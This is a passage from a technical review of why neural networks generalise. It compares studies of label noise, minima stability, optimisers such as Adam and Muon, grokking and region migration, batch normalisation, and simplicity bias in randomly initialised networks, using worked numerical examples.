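The choice of step probably explains why two studies seem to disagree about label noise. Dherin and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 after mislabeling up to 25% of the training images, and found that GC fell as the share of wrong labels rose. A fully connected network on MNIST gave the same result. In Khromov and Singh's experiments, shuffling more of the labels raised the lower Lipschitz bound, up to the point where the network could no longer fit them.

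Capacity doesn't explain the difference. ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, far more than it needs to memorise 50,000 labels. Khromov and Singh's convolutional networks had between about 10,000 and 609,000 weights, and the larger ones still became steeper as the noise increased.

The two groups measured at different points in training. Dherin and colleagues recorded GC at peak test accuracy, which usually comes before a network has memorised many wrong labels. Khromov and Singh trained for at least 1,000 epochs, stopping when the loss gradient had almost vanished or after 20,000 epochs, by which time a large network has fitted the wrong labels.

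Before a network memorises wrong labels, they should make it less confident, which lowers GC. If 25% of the labels are wrong and spread evenly over the other nine classes, the best prediction gives the right class a probability of 0.75 and each other class about 0.028. The right class's logit must then exceed the others by log(0.75/0.028), or about 3.3. With 5% wrong labels, the gap is 5.1. If the logits differ only in scale, GC is (5.1/3.3)², or about 2.4, times lower with 25% wrong labels than with 5%. Memorisation raises GC, because the network must change its output sharply around each wrongly labelled image.

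The two measures could also move in opposite directions within one network. GC is an average and the lower Lipschitz bound is a maximum, so a few steep regions around mislabeled examples could raise the bound without changing GC much. Measuring both at peak test accuracy and again at the end of training would distinguish between these explanations.

Neither experiment tests the theory that Dherin and colleagues cite for label noise, because that theory concerns *fresh* noise, drawn anew at every step. With fresh noise of variance τ², the squared error in the hidden penalty averages ε² + τ². When the network fits the true labels exactly, the penalty for single-example steps is still

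(η/4)τ²‖∇_θf(x)‖²,

so the pressure on sensitivity never disappears. Both groups corrupted the labels once, before training. Such errors are part of the target, and once the network has memorised them, the hidden penalty vanishes as usual.

### Minima that are too sharp for the step size

The stability theory concerns which minima gradient descent can settle at. Near a minimum, the loss is shaped roughly like a bowl. In a direction with curvature λ, each step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 5, the distance halves at each step. With λ = 25, the factor is −1.5, so each step lands on the other side of the bottom, 1.5 times as far away. Gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if the largest curvature is at most 2/η, which is 20 here.

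This condition limits the function because curvature depends on sensitivity to the weights. If a network fits a single example exactly under the loss ½(f(x) − y)², the largest curvature is ‖∇_θf(x)‖². Combining the stability condition with the inequality for the first layer gives

‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ (2/η) · σ_max(W)² / (1 + ‖x‖²).

With n examples, the loss averages their curvatures, so this simple bound for each example becomes n times weaker. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, also use the first layer to connect flat minima with small input gradients. Their limit on these gradients applies when the inputs are not very small and the first layer's weights are not very large, and it tightens with a larger learning rate or a smaller batch.

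Small batches tighten the stability limit on curvature because the loss on a single example can be much sharper than the average loss. Suppose the losses on two examples have curvatures of 30 and 2 in the same direction. Their average is 16, so full-batch training with a learning rate of η = 0.1 is stable. If training alternates between the two examples, the distance from the minimum is multiplied by −2 and then by 0.8, so it grows by 60% every two steps.

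In the network f(x) = vwx, stability can cap the slope. If the inputs have a mean square of 1, the curvature at an exact fit is v² + w², which is at least 2|vw|. Gradient descent with learning rate η can settle there only if |vw| ≤ 1/η, so with η = 0.1 the slope can't exceed 10. Gradient descent therefore can't settle at an exact fit to data on a line of slope 12, even though one exists.

Unlike the hidden penalty, this condition still applies when the error is zero, at least with squared-error loss. It constrains a confident classifier less. For two classes, the curvature of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the difference between the logits is q(1 − q), where q is the probability of the correct class. At q = 0.9999 the curvature is about 0.0001, so the minimum can be stable even if the logits are very sensitive to the weights.

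The two theories also apply best at different step sizes. At the edge of stability, where ηλ = 2, a step multiplies the distance from the minimum by −1, but a flow down the modified loss would multiply it by e^(−4), or about 0.02, so the derivation of the hidden penalty is no longer accurate there. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) report in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* that gradient descent often operates in this regime, with the largest curvature hovering around 2/η.

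### What stability guarantees about the function

Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, worked out what stability implies for two-layer ReLU networks with one input. If such a network interpolates its data at a stable minimum, there is an upper limit on

∫ |f″(x)| w(x) dx,

where w(x) is a weighting that depends on the data. Larger steps lower the limit. For a ReLU network, the integral of |f″| is the sum of all the changes in slope. The line f(x) = 10x scores zero, and a zigzag with 100 bends between slopes of 0.1 and −0.1 scores 20. This result therefore limits bending, which GC does not measure, and it doesn't directly limit steepness.

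The weighting is largest near the centre of the training data and smaller towards the edges, so a stable solution can bend more sharply at the edges. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023) extends the result to functions of several inputs and gives an example of a function that violates the stability condition for every positive step size.

Weak control at the edges becomes a serious problem in high dimensions, where most of the space is near an edge. In a ball of radius 1, the outer shell of thickness 0.1 contains 19% of the volume in two dimensions but 99.997% in a hundred. Liang and colleagues proved that stability still implies generalisation for two-layer ReLU networks, even if they don't interpolate, but the guarantee weakens rapidly as the number of inputs grows. With n training examples and d inputs, the generalisation gap shrinks at least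 as fast as n^(−1/(2d+2)), up to logarithmic factors. They also proved that no guarantee of this kind can improve on n^(−2/(d+1)). Even at that rate, halving the gap takes about 45 times as much data with ten inputs, and about 10¹⁵ times as much with a hundred.

The weakness comes from an effect called neural shattering. In high dimensions, it is easy for a ReLU unit to point in a direction where only a few training points activate it. The loss averages over all the data, so a unit that is active for one point in 10,000 adds only a ten-thousandth of its curvature at that point to the curvature of the loss. It can therefore have very large weights without making the minimum unstable.

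Liang and colleagues saw this in simulations. Gradient descent with a large learning rate produced units with large weights that were active on very few inputs, and the mean squared error was about 1.105, compared with about 0.055 with a weight penalty. The penalty prevents shattering because it counts large weights in full, however rarely the unit is active. Low-norm solutions also have guarantees that avoid the exponential dependence on dimension. These are worst-case results for shallow networks, and real images have structure that may make them easier to learn. But the results show that a large learning rate can't always replace a weight penalty.

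### Noise and the number of weight settings

Random noise may favour simple functions even without a penalty or a stability limit, because some functions correspond to more weight settings than others. Portilheiro and colleagues studied this effect in Langevin dynamics, in which the weights move to reduce the loss while uniform random noise pushes them in every direction. After a long time, the probability that the network computes a given function depends on the function's loss and the volume of weight settings that produce it.

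For the network f(x) = vwx, the effect disappears and only the loss matters. In two-layer linear networks with full weight matrices, the effect favours functions of low rank. ReLU networks can reach an extreme called "heat death", in which units become inactive and the output shrinks to zero.

They also simulated a linear network whose target was the 4 × 4 identity matrix, which has four modes of strength 1. Over 2,048 runs without any weight penalty, the distribution of the two weakest modes approached the theory's prediction and differed from what the loss alone would produce. However, the noise in SGD is not uniform, and its strength depends on the data and the weights. The result therefore shows a possible cause of simplicity, but not how much that cause contributes in practice.

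### Adam and Muon

The theories above describe gradient descent or SGD, but most large models use other optimisers. Khromov and Singh compared SGD with Adam on their narrow MNIST1D network, using the same learning rate and schedule. Adam reached their stopping criterion after about 1,100 epochs, compared with 83,000 for SGD, but the network trained with Adam had much higher Lipschitz bounds, both after the same number of epochs and at the end of each run. Adam also moved the weights further.

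Adam can take much larger steps than SGD at the same learning rate. It divides each gradient by its typical recent size, so every weight can move by roughly the learning rate at each step, even when the gradients are tiny. At the stopping point, the gradient had a norm of about 0.01. With a learning rate of 0.005, one SGD step moves the weights a total distance of about 0.00005, while one Adam step can move the network's 12,800 weights a total distance of up to about 0.57. The experiment shows that this Adam recipe produces a steeper function, but it doesn't show whether this is due to Adam's update rule or its larger steps.

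Dherin and colleagues found that higher Adam learning rates gave lower geometric complexity in ResNet18 for most of training, as with SGD. The effect of batch size was clear under SGD but ambiguous under Adam.

Muon, a newer optimiser used to train DeepSeek-V4, changes the order of learning. It takes the update for each weight matrix and makes all its non-zero singular values approximately equal to 1, so weak and strong directions advance at the same speed. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analyse a simplified version without momentum. In a two-layer linear network whose weights start near zero and line up with the modes, the two weights for each mode grow as

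u = v = t, so s = t²,

until the mode reaches its true strength σ at t = √σ. For modes of strength 3 and 1, both have strength 1 at t = 1. The weak mode is then complete, and GC is 2. The strong mode continues until t = 1.73, when GC reaches 10. With gradient descent, GC reaches about 9 before the weak mode contributes much. Both methods end at the same function, so an optimiser can lose simple-first learning without ending at a more complex solution.

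When the data allow several solutions, the optimisers can reach different ones. Dragutinović and colleagues built a linear network with seven input encoders and seven output decoders, joined by a shared layer. Each encoder represented the same four numbers in a different way, and training covered only 14 of the 49 encoder-decoder pairs. SGD and the simplified Muon both fitted the training pairs perfectly. The SGD network also gave correct outputs for the unseen pairs, and its shared layer had an effective rank of about 4, the minimum for the task. The simplified Muon network memorised the training pairs, and its shared layer had a much higher effective rank.

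SGD and the full Muon optimiser differed in a similar way when training a small transformer to count around a cycle of eight numbers. The training sequences moved forwards by 1, 2 or 3, or backwards by 1 or 3. The SGD network could count backwards by 2, which was not in the training data, almost as well as forwards by 2, but the Muon network did poorly. The SGD network relied more on one attention head and had nearly low-rank weights, while the Muon network used both heads more equally. These experiments show that the optimiser can determine whether a network finds a simple shared rule. The evidence for simplicity is the rank of the weights and the use of the heads, neither of which determines how steep the function is.

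## What happens to complexity after the data are fitted

Gradient descent keeps changing a network after it has fitted its training data. The cross-entropy loss can always fall a little further, and a weight penalty, if there is one, continues to shrink the weights. In 2022 Power and colleagues described small transformers that memorised their training examples in modular arithmetic but learned to answer unseen examples correctly only after much more training. They called this delayed generalisation grokking. In *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (de Mello Koch and Ghosh, 2025), a transformer learning division modulo 96 had almost no training error after about 5,000 steps but needed about 100,000 to generalise.

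Image classifiers usually do well on new images by the time they fit their training images, so grokking rarely shows in their test accuracy. Humayun and colleagues therefore tracked accuracy on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make the network err. They made these examples with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the loss and limits the total change to each pixel. Accuracy on these examples measures the network's robustness, which is relevant here only as another way to probe the function near the data.

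PGD relies on the gradient of the loss, which almost vanishes when a network is very confident, so a fragile network can look robust. Humayun and colleagues also saw a late rise in robustness to AutoAttack, a stronger collection of attacks, so vanishing gradients probably don't explain their results.

### Region boundaries move away from the data

Humayun and colleagues tracked local complexity (LC), the density of region boundaries near data points, while training a fully connected ReLU network on 1,000 MNIST images. The network had 4 layers of width 200. Training ran for 100,000 steps with batches of 200, or 20,000 passes through the data.

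LC near the training images fell at first and then rose, and boundaries became denser around the training images than around test images. In most of the experiments, LC kept rising until the network had fitted its data. After about 10,000 steps LC began to fall again, and accuracy on adversarial examples started to improve at about the same time.

A ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation followed a similar course. Its test accuracy levelled off before the late fall in LC. It started becoming robust to adversarial images after about 10,000 steps, and by 200,000 steps it was almost as accurate on them as on ordinary test images.

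The first fall in complexity depends on the starting weights, and it disappeared in MNIST networks whose initial weights were eight times their usual size. The last phase began earlier in wider and deeper networks, with larger batches, and with more correctly labelled data. Adding data with random labels delayed it, mainly by lengthening the rise.

In the MNIST network, LC also fell around randomly chosen points during the last phase, so the region boundaries had not simply scattered. Humayun and colleagues computed the exact linear regions on a plane through three training images and found the region boundaries concentrated along the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. They call this region migration. After 95,381 steps of a run that began with the enlarged weights, they counted the regions in four patches of equal area. The two patches near the decision boundary had 88,362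 and 123,156 regions, while the two farther away had about 32,000 and 33,000.

They found the same late fall in LC in two kinds of transformer. In one, trained on modular addition, the fall coincided with grokking. The other had 12 layers and learned to predict the next character of Shakespeare's text. Its LC began to fall before test accuracy peaked and kept falling while robustness improved. On a plane through three training points, LC was high near the points after 197 steps, but after 372,759 steps it was concentrated away from them, especially in the deeper layers. The attacks used to test this network's robustness changed the vectors that represent characters, so the altered inputs need not correspond to any real text.

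### Batch normalisation keeps boundaries near the data

Batch normalisation standardises each unit's input over the current batch, then rescales and shifts the result. If w·x has mean m and standard deviation s over the batch, a ReLU unit receives

γ(w·x − m)/s + β,

where the network learns γ and β. The unit switches where w·x = m − (β/γ)s. At the usual starting values, γ = 1 and β = 0, the boundary passes through the mean of the batch. If β/γ later becomes 0.2, the boundary sits a fifth of a standard deviation away, still in the middle of the data. An ordinary bias has no such anchor and can push a boundary past every data point. Batch normalisation also cancels that bias, because adding a constant to w·x changes m by the same amount.

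When Humayun and colleagues added batch normalisation to a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, LC was higher, its first fall disappeared, its late fall was weaker, and delayed robustness did not appear. In a ResNet18 with batch normalisation trained on the full ImageNet dataset, LC around test images rose throughout the training run. Batch normalisation is standard in networks of this kind, so the "always" in their title, *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, is too strong.

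In *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks* (May 2026), Qi, Wei and colleagues measured the effect of batch normalisation on regions more directly. They trained matching networks with and without it on three sets of 200 points in a plane. After 100 epochs, they counted every region in a window around the centre of the data. Networks with one layer of 128 units averaged between 2,238 and 3,968 regions without batch normalisation, depending on the dataset, and between 5,830 and 6,784 with it. For a network with three such layers, the averages were 29,351 without it and 161,100 with it.

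With one layer and two inputs, the number of regions in a window is one, plus the number of lines that cut it, plus the number of pairs of lines that cross inside it. Ten lines make 11 regions if none cross in the window and 56 if every pair does. Batch normalisation draws the lines towards the same central point, where they are more likely to cross. Crossings accounted for at least 80% of the additional regions in every one-layer comparison.

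Qi and colleagues proved the counting formula and the position of the boundaries for a given batch. They did not prove that training with batch normalisation produces more cuts and crossings on average, but their experiments support it. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, where counting regions is infeasible, they confirmed only that boundaries lay closer to the centre of the data.

The centre of the data differs from the neighbourhood of each data point, and it may lie close to the decision boundary. Training was also short, at only 400 steps (100 epochs on 200 points, in batches of 64). The experiments explain why batch normalisation might prevent region migration, but they were too short to test whether it does.

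### Low-dimensional features and small weights

Patel and Montúfar looked for a theoretical reason for the late fall. In their version of LC, each unit contributes the size of its input gradient, weighted by how close the data lie to its threshold, so anything that limits the gradients also limits LC.

One such limit comes from low-dimensional features. Take the Jacobian of the weighted inputs to the n_ℓ units of layer ℓ, with respect to the network's input. Its rank is the number of independent directions in which these features can change when the input changes slightly. Patel and Montúfar call its average over the data the local rank, LR_ℓ. If no singular value of the Jacobian exceeds G, a Jacobian of rank r has a Frobenius norm of at most G√r, and the gradients of the layer's units add up to at most √n_ℓ times that norm. The weighting is never more than 1/(σ√(2π)), where σ is the standard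 deviation of the noise on the biases, so

LC ≤ G/(σ√(2π)) · Σ √(n_ℓ · LR_ℓ), with the sum running over the hidden layers.

If every local rank falls from 100 to 25 while G stays the same, this upper bound halves. Patel and Montúfar's version uses the number of inputs in place of √n_ℓ, and it can fail for a network with few inputs and wide layers. For MNIST images and layers of 200 units, their version is valid but 55 times looser.

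LC does not have to fall when its upper bound does. In a four-layer network that learned a map between two sets of Gaussian variables, LC and the local rank both dropped suddenly late in training. On other datasets, the local rank changed in less simple ways.

Small weights also limit LC, because a unit's gradient is at most the product of the norms of the weight matrices leading to it. Patel and Montúfar state this bound using the smallest weight norm that could produce the same function. But their LC depends on the actual weights as well as the function, so in general the bound holds only for the norm of those weights.

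They use a theory of grokking to connect this ceiling to the timing of the fall. In the theory, training with weight decay first keeps the weights close to their starting values, then approaches a solution with small weights that still classifies every training example by a fixed margin. They call this step heuristic because the theory requires smooth networks and ReLU networks have kinks. Their informal result is that, if the theory's estimate of the late weight norm also holds for ReLU networks, LC is at most of order log(1/λ), where λ is the strength of the weight decay. Raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 would then halve the ceiling. They also prove a bound without this assumption, but it applies only at the global optimum of the margin problem, which training may not reach.

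In their experiments, stronger weight decay usually gave lower LC. However, Humayun and colleagues used no weight decay in their standard CIFAR-10 and transformer runs, and LC still fell late in training. When they varied weight decay, strong values lowered the peak of LC but delayed or removed the late fall. The late fall therefore doesn't require weight decay, though weight decay may help set the level of LC.

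### Bends within and between classes

If boundaries move to the decision boundary, a straight path between two points of the same class should cross fewer of them after training, and a path between points of different classes should cross more. In September 2026, Özkan and Hirsch reported this pattern in networks that classify breast tumours as malignant or benign. They drew line segments between held-out examples and counted how often hidden units switched along the same segments before and after training. Nearly all of these switches bend the output.

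Before training, a network with two layers of 64 units averaged 46.5 switches between two malignant tumours and 70.6 between tumours of different classes. The table gives the average change after 300 epochs.

| Ends of the segment | Two layers of 64 | Three layers of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Both malignant | −24.1% | −27.3% |
| Both benign | −22.5% | −25.9% |
| One malignant, one benign | +18.6% | +15.5% |
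| Two random points | −4.3% | −9.2% |

A general loss of bends is an unlikely explanation, because the change between random points was small. The effect also grew with depth. In the first layer of the deeper network, switches between malignant tumours fell by 7.7% and switches between classes rose by 7.6%. In the third layer, the former fell by 48.5% and the latter rose by 30.5%.

Özkan and Hirsch trained 50 networks of each depth, with five random starts on each of ten training-test splits. For segments between tumours, the change had the same direction in all 50, so a lucky split or start does not explain it. But every split used the same 569 tumours, so this consistency is not evidence about other datasets. The networks had only 30 inputs and classified about 97% of the test cases correctly. Results could differ on a problem with thousands of pixels and many overlapping classes.

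The timing also differs from the MNIST experiment. Each epoch was a single step, and the gap between the two kinds of segment widened steadily, mostly by epochs 150 to 300. Boundaries can therefore shift towards the space between classes without a long delay. The experiment supports redistribution, but it does not isolate a separate phase after fitting.

### The linear mapping number and the two-phase account

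Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, introduced a measure that does not need region boundaries, so it also works for smooth units. For two inputs i and j, they compute the network's output at 21 evenly spaced points on the line segment between the inputs, then the squared correlation between each output coordinate and position on the segment. Lᵢⱼ is the average of these squared correlations over the coordinates. It is 1 if the output changes linearly along the segment and 0 if it traces a symmetric parabola.

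These values form a matrix with ones on the diagonal. Dividing the absolute values of its eigenvalues by their sum gives numbers pᵢ that add up to 1, and the linear mapping number (LMN) is

LMN = 2^S, where S = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

For two inputs, the LMN is 1 when L₁₂ = 1, because one linear map serves both, and 2 when L₁₂ = 0. When L₁₂ = 0.5, the normalised eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and the LMN is about 1.75. If many inputs fall into c equal groups, with perfect linearity inside each group and none between groups, the LMN is c. Multiplying the outputs by a constant doesn't change the LMN.

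Liu and colleagues trained three-layer networks on addition modulo 31, on combining permutations of four objects and on the bitwise logical operation XOR. In all three tasks, the LMN decreased between memorisation and generalisation. On modular addition, the network memorised its training examples by about step 200 and generalised by about step 7,600. The network was almost linear at the start, so its complexity rose during fitting and then fell.

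In the XOR task, the LMN briefly rose again after the network had generalised, with turning points at 15 and 20. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network switched between treating each of the five digits as three cases and treating it as four, since 5 × 3 = 15 and 5 × 4 = 20, but they did not examine the inside of the network to check this.

These results describe the part of the network between the first hidden layer and the output. The LMN levelled off soon after memorisation when it was measured across all the layers, starting from the input embeddings (the vectors that represent the inputs). The evidence for late simplification therefore depends on which part of the network one measures.

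De Mello Koch and Ghosh combine this work with region migration in a two-phase account. In their view, a network first fits the data quickly and then slowly compresses what it has learned, discarding details of the inputs that don't help predict the labels. They measured how much a hidden layer's activity reveals about the input, known as mutual information, but did not measure the LMN or LC. In transformers trained without weight decay on modular division and on permutations of five objects, mutual information rose during fitting and then fell as the networks generalised.

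They also argue that the total number of linear regions falls in the second phase, but this is harder to support. LC could fall near data points while the total stays constant if the boundaries moved elsewhere, and Özkan and Hirsch found more bends between classes after training. Liu and colleagues caution that findings of compression based on mutual information are sensitive to technical details.

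### How complexity can rise and fall at once

Khromov and Singh found that the steepest slope at the training points can keep growing for tens of thousands of epochs. This is compatible with a late fall in LC. Suppose a network has one input, x, and the sign of its output, f(x), determines the predicted class. One class is at x = −1 and the other at x = 1. The function passes through zero at x = 0, with slope b within a distance w on either side and slope a beyond that. Early in training, w = 0.9, b = 1 and a = 0.5. Late in training, w = 0.2, b = 20 and a = 2.

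| Measure | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared slope at the data (GC) | 0.25 | 4 |
| Largest slope | 1 | 20 |
| Bends within 0.5 of each data point | 1 | 0 |
| Total number of bends | 2 | 2 |
| Size of the output at the data | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| GC divided by the squared output | 0.28 | 0.13 |

Both bends have moved towards the decision boundary, so LC near the data has fallen to zero. GC has grown sixteenfold, and the largest slope twentyfold. Much of the rise in GC is due to larger outputs, and GC corrected for output size has roughly halved. The largest slope has grown even relative to the output, because the function now changes mostly in a narrow strip between the classes.

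Real networks show parts of this pattern. In a network that was grokking, Humayun and colleagues found that the steepest regions lay along the decision boundary, where the other boundaries were gathering. In one MNIST experiment by Patel and Montúfar, average steepness near the data fell along with LC while robustness improved, but in another it spiked as LC fell.

### Cause or accompaniment

The example also shows why a fall in LC can't explain robustness by itself. An input at x = 1 must move a distance of 1 to change class, both early and late in training. A linear approximation at that input stays exact for a distance of only 0.1 towards the decision boundary early on, and for 0.8 later. Large linear regions make the function near a data point more predictable, but the point is robust only if the slope there is also small relative to the margin.

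Humayun and colleagues claim that migration causes grokking. Their best evidence is that the second fall in LC always came before delayed generalisation or delayed robustness, and that batch normalisation weakened the fall and removed delayed robustness. We would also expect this order if some other change, such as learning better features, first simplified the function near the data and later improved accuracy. The batch normalisation result doesn't isolate the effect of migration either, because batch normalisation changes the optimisation as well as the position of the boundaries. Humayun and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why boundaries first gather around the data and then leave, or why they leave so late.

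The late fall in LC can't be the main cause of ordinary generalisation in image classifiers, because the ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 had already reached its final test accuracy when LC began to fall. The case for a causal role is stronger for robustness and for grokking in arithmetic, where the improvement comes after the fall begins. To test whether the fall causes these improvements, researchers would have to move region boundaries away from the data without also changing the margins, the slopes at the data or the decision boundary.

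## Do different architectures end at similar complexity?

In experiments by Humayun and colleagues, batch normalisation kept region boundaries close to the training data, so part of a trained network's complexity comes from its architecture. Differences between architectures are easiest to see before training, when the function depends only on the architecture and the random weights.

### Networks with random weights

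For *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues built small fully connected networks with two inputs and one output. They randomly drew the biases uniformly between −1 and 1 and the weights from a standard range, which they then enlarged to test the effect of larger weights. Evaluating each network on a 64 × 64 grid of inputs gave an image of the function, with brightness representing the output. They measured each image's Fourier complexity, average polynomial order and Lempel–Ziv compressibility.

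| Component | Complexity of the random network |
|---|---|
| ReLU units | Low at any depth and weight size |
| GELU, Swish or SELU units (relatives of ReLU) | Low, rising slightly with depth and weight size |
| Tanh, Gaussian or sine units | Rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| Layer normalisation | No longer depends on weight size |
| Residual connections | Low for every kind of unit, at any depth |
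| Gating | Rises with depth and weight size, even with ReLU units |
| Greater width | No change |

In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number scales the output but doesn't change its shape, because max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z) for any positive c. With tanh units, the shape depends on the size of the weights. Between −1 and 1, tanh(0.1x) is almost a straight line and tanh(10x) is almost a step, and later layers can turn one step into several. The frequency of a sine unit, sin(wx), is proportional to w. Layer normalisation removes this dependence on weight size by dividing the inputs to a layer's units by their standard deviation. Residual connections let signals bypass the nonlinear units.

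Gating means multiplying one signal in the network by another, and multiplication creates new frequencies. For example,

sin(3x) · sin(5x) = ½cos(2x) − ½cos(8x),

so two waves of frequencies 3 and 5 produce one of frequency 8. Repeating this in every layer can push the frequencies up quickly.

Whether width increases complexity depends on the measure. Hanin and Rolnick proved that the average number of linear regions along a line in a random ReLU network grows roughly in proportion to the number of units, so a wider network bends more often than a narrower one. But each bend is small, and together they average out to a function with the same mix of frequencies as the narrower network.

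Teney and colleagues also tested GPT-2, a transformer language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. They gave it one random token and had it generate 100 more, always taking the highest-scoring token. Over 1,000 such sequences, the standard model produced fairly compressible text. Replacing its GELU units with ReLU lowered the complexity, while SELU, tanh and sine units raised it. Gaussian units gave simple sequences at first, but some of the most complex ones when the researchers increased the scaling in the layer normalisation. Adding transformer blocks magnified these differences.

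The pattern matches that of the small networks, but the measurement is less direct because it detects repetition, a consequence of simplicity, instead of mapping the function itself. The model's output becomes part of its next input, so a function that barely responds to its context will produce repetitive output.

### Why depth can seem to make a network simpler

Dherin and colleagues found that geometric complexity (GC) approaches zero as random networks get deeper. They used networks with 150,528 inputs, 1,000 outputs and 1 to 64 layers of 500 units, and measured GC at 100 random points. This seems to conflict with *Neural Redshift*, in which depth never made a plain network simpler and sometimes made it much more complex.

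The scale of the output explains most of the difference. Suppose the biases are zero and each weight has mean zero and variance v divided by the number of inputs to its layer. Each ReLU layer then switches off half of its units on average, which halves the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. With H hidden layers and k outputs, the average GC is

k · v^(H+1) / 2^H.

For v = 1, which is close to one of the schemes Dherin and colleagues used, a network with 1,000 outputs has an average GC of 500 with one hidden layer, about 1 with ten, and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ with 64. For v = 2, another common choice, the average is 2,000 at every depth. With v = 1, the average also declines with depth in networks of sigmoid units, because a sigmoid's slope never exceeds ¼ and each layer therefore divides the average by at least 16.

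Fourier complexity isn't affected by this shrinkage because it doesn't depend on the scale of the output. A deep random network can therefore be almost flat and still have any shape. We also can't infer much about the trained network from low initial GC, because training has to enlarge the output to fit the data.

### The argument from random sampling

Valle Pérez, Mingard and colleagues have used the simplicity of random networks to explain what trained networks learn. Mingard and colleagues made the case most recently in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, which appeared in a journal in 2025. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, set out the reasoning in terms of probability. Let P(f) be the chance that random weights compute the function f. If we keep drawing weights and discard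 every network that fails to fit the training set S, the chance of ending with f is

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise,

where P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. The data rule out some functions but don't change the odds between the rest. If a simple function with probability 10⁻⁵ and a complicated one with probability 10⁻¹² both fit, the simple one is still ten million times as likely.

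Researchers train networks by gradient descent, not by drawing random weights until some fit the data, so the argument also requires gradient descent to reach each function with about the same probability as random drawing would. Bhattamishra and colleagues cite 2021 experiments in which Mingard and colleagues found that the two sets of probabilities approximately agree across a range of architectures and datasets. Chiang and colleagues also reported that random networks found without gradient descent generalise well if they fit the training data. Teney and colleagues replicated this with a different loss, but not when they used a special architecture with no bias towards low frequencies, so the result depends on the architecture.

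That special network adds up sine waves of every available frequency, and training sets only their heights and positions. With random weights, its output looks like white noise. Teney and colleagues trained it by gradient descent on some of a photograph's pixels. It fitted those pixels perfectly, but its predictions for the others looked essentially random, which shows that gradient descent does not produce simple functions in every architecture.

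A simple function can be more likely than any particular complex function even when most draws are complex, which leaves a gap in the argument. Suppose there are ten simple functions with probability 0.01 each and 9,000 complex ones with probability 0.0001 each. Each simple function is a hundred times as likely as each complex one, but 90% of draws are complex. In *Neural Redshift*, almost every draw of a ReLU network had low complexity, so the problem doesn't arise there, although those networks had only two inputs. Fitting a training set can also shift the balance toward complex functions if many more of them than simple ones fit it.

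### Does training forget where it started?

Das and colleagues conclude that the simplicity preference that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training rather than from the random initial network. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the initial weight scale mattered under SGD with a low learning rate, but not under a standard recipe that combined a high learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images. The standard recipe also gave the best accuracy, 94.2%.

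A model with two weights shows what erasing the start involves. Let f(x) = abx, and let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to the product ab. Gradient flow gives

da/dt = −bg and db/dt = −ag,

so a² − b² never changes, however long training lasts. A weight penalty adds −λa and −λb to these equations, and a² − b² then shrinks as e^(−2λt). Finite steps and adaptive optimisers also break the conservation law.

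Das and colleagues therefore measure forgetting by accumulated regularisation rather than epochs. For SGD without a penalty, they add up the squared learning rates over all steps and divide by the batch size. With batches of 128 and a starting learning rate of 0.001, the result is about 0.0007 after 300 epochs and only 0.012 after 5,000, and the spread in accuracy stayed near 26 percentage points. For weight decay, they add up the learning rates and multiply by λ. The spread was still 17.4 points at a total of 0.94, but less than one point at 4.7.

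These results are weaker evidence against the sampling argument than they seem. The experiments vary the size of the starting weights and measure accuracy, not the complexity of the function. The networks also use batch normalisation, which cancels most of the effect of weight size on the function, so the runs probably began with similar functions. Weight size still affects how far each step turns the weights. Making weights followed by batch normalisation 25 times larger reduces the relative size of an SGD step by a factor of about 625, which hinders training whether or not the initial function was simple.

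More importantly, every run used a ResNet. The result of training can be independent of the starting point and still depend on the architecture, since the architecture determines which functions are easy to reach from any starting point.

### Initial and final complexity

Teney and colleagues make this distinction themselves. They propose that

C(trained network) = g(C(random network)),

where C is a measure of complexity and g is an unknown increasing function. If they are right, training preserves the order of architectures from simple to complex but can change the gaps between them.

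One experiment trained networks to reproduce a single picture by predicting each pixel's brightness from its two coordinates. The networks had three layers of 64 units. They were trained on 40% of the pixels of a 64 × 64 photograph of a cameraman, then evaluated on the full grid. Networks with ReLU and similar activations smoothed out fine detail, though they could still produce sharp edges where the training pixels required them. Tanh, Gaussian and sine networks with large starting weights filled the picture with high-frequency patterns. The amount of high-frequency structure before training correlated strongly with the amount afterwards.

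The contrast also appeared on an artificial image made from two sine waves. The training set contained only the sparse peaks and troughs, and each architecture filled the large gaps between them differently.

Earlier work by Ramasinghe and colleagues suggested that a complex starting function causes a complex final one. Teney and colleagues disagree, based on preliminary experiments in which they trained ReLU and tanh networks on high-frequency waves, then on lower-frequency ones. The ReLU networks lost the high-frequency waves sooner, but with enough training the influence of the first task disappeared in both types of network. The architecture is therefore a better explanation than the starting function for the correlation between initial and final complexity.

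Another test was to shuffle the trained weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement. This returned ReLU networks to their initial low complexity, while the other networks kept some of the complexity they had gained. A trained ReLU network can therefore compute a complex function that random weights of the same sizes would almost never produce.

This is good evidence that the choice of unit still matters after training, but the researchers did not stop the networks at equal training error, so some of the smoothness of ReLU networks could reflect an incomplete fit. Trained ReLU networks also differed depending on the size of their starting weights, although random ReLU networks did not. The researchers suspect that large starting weights made training harder.

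### Average sensitivity

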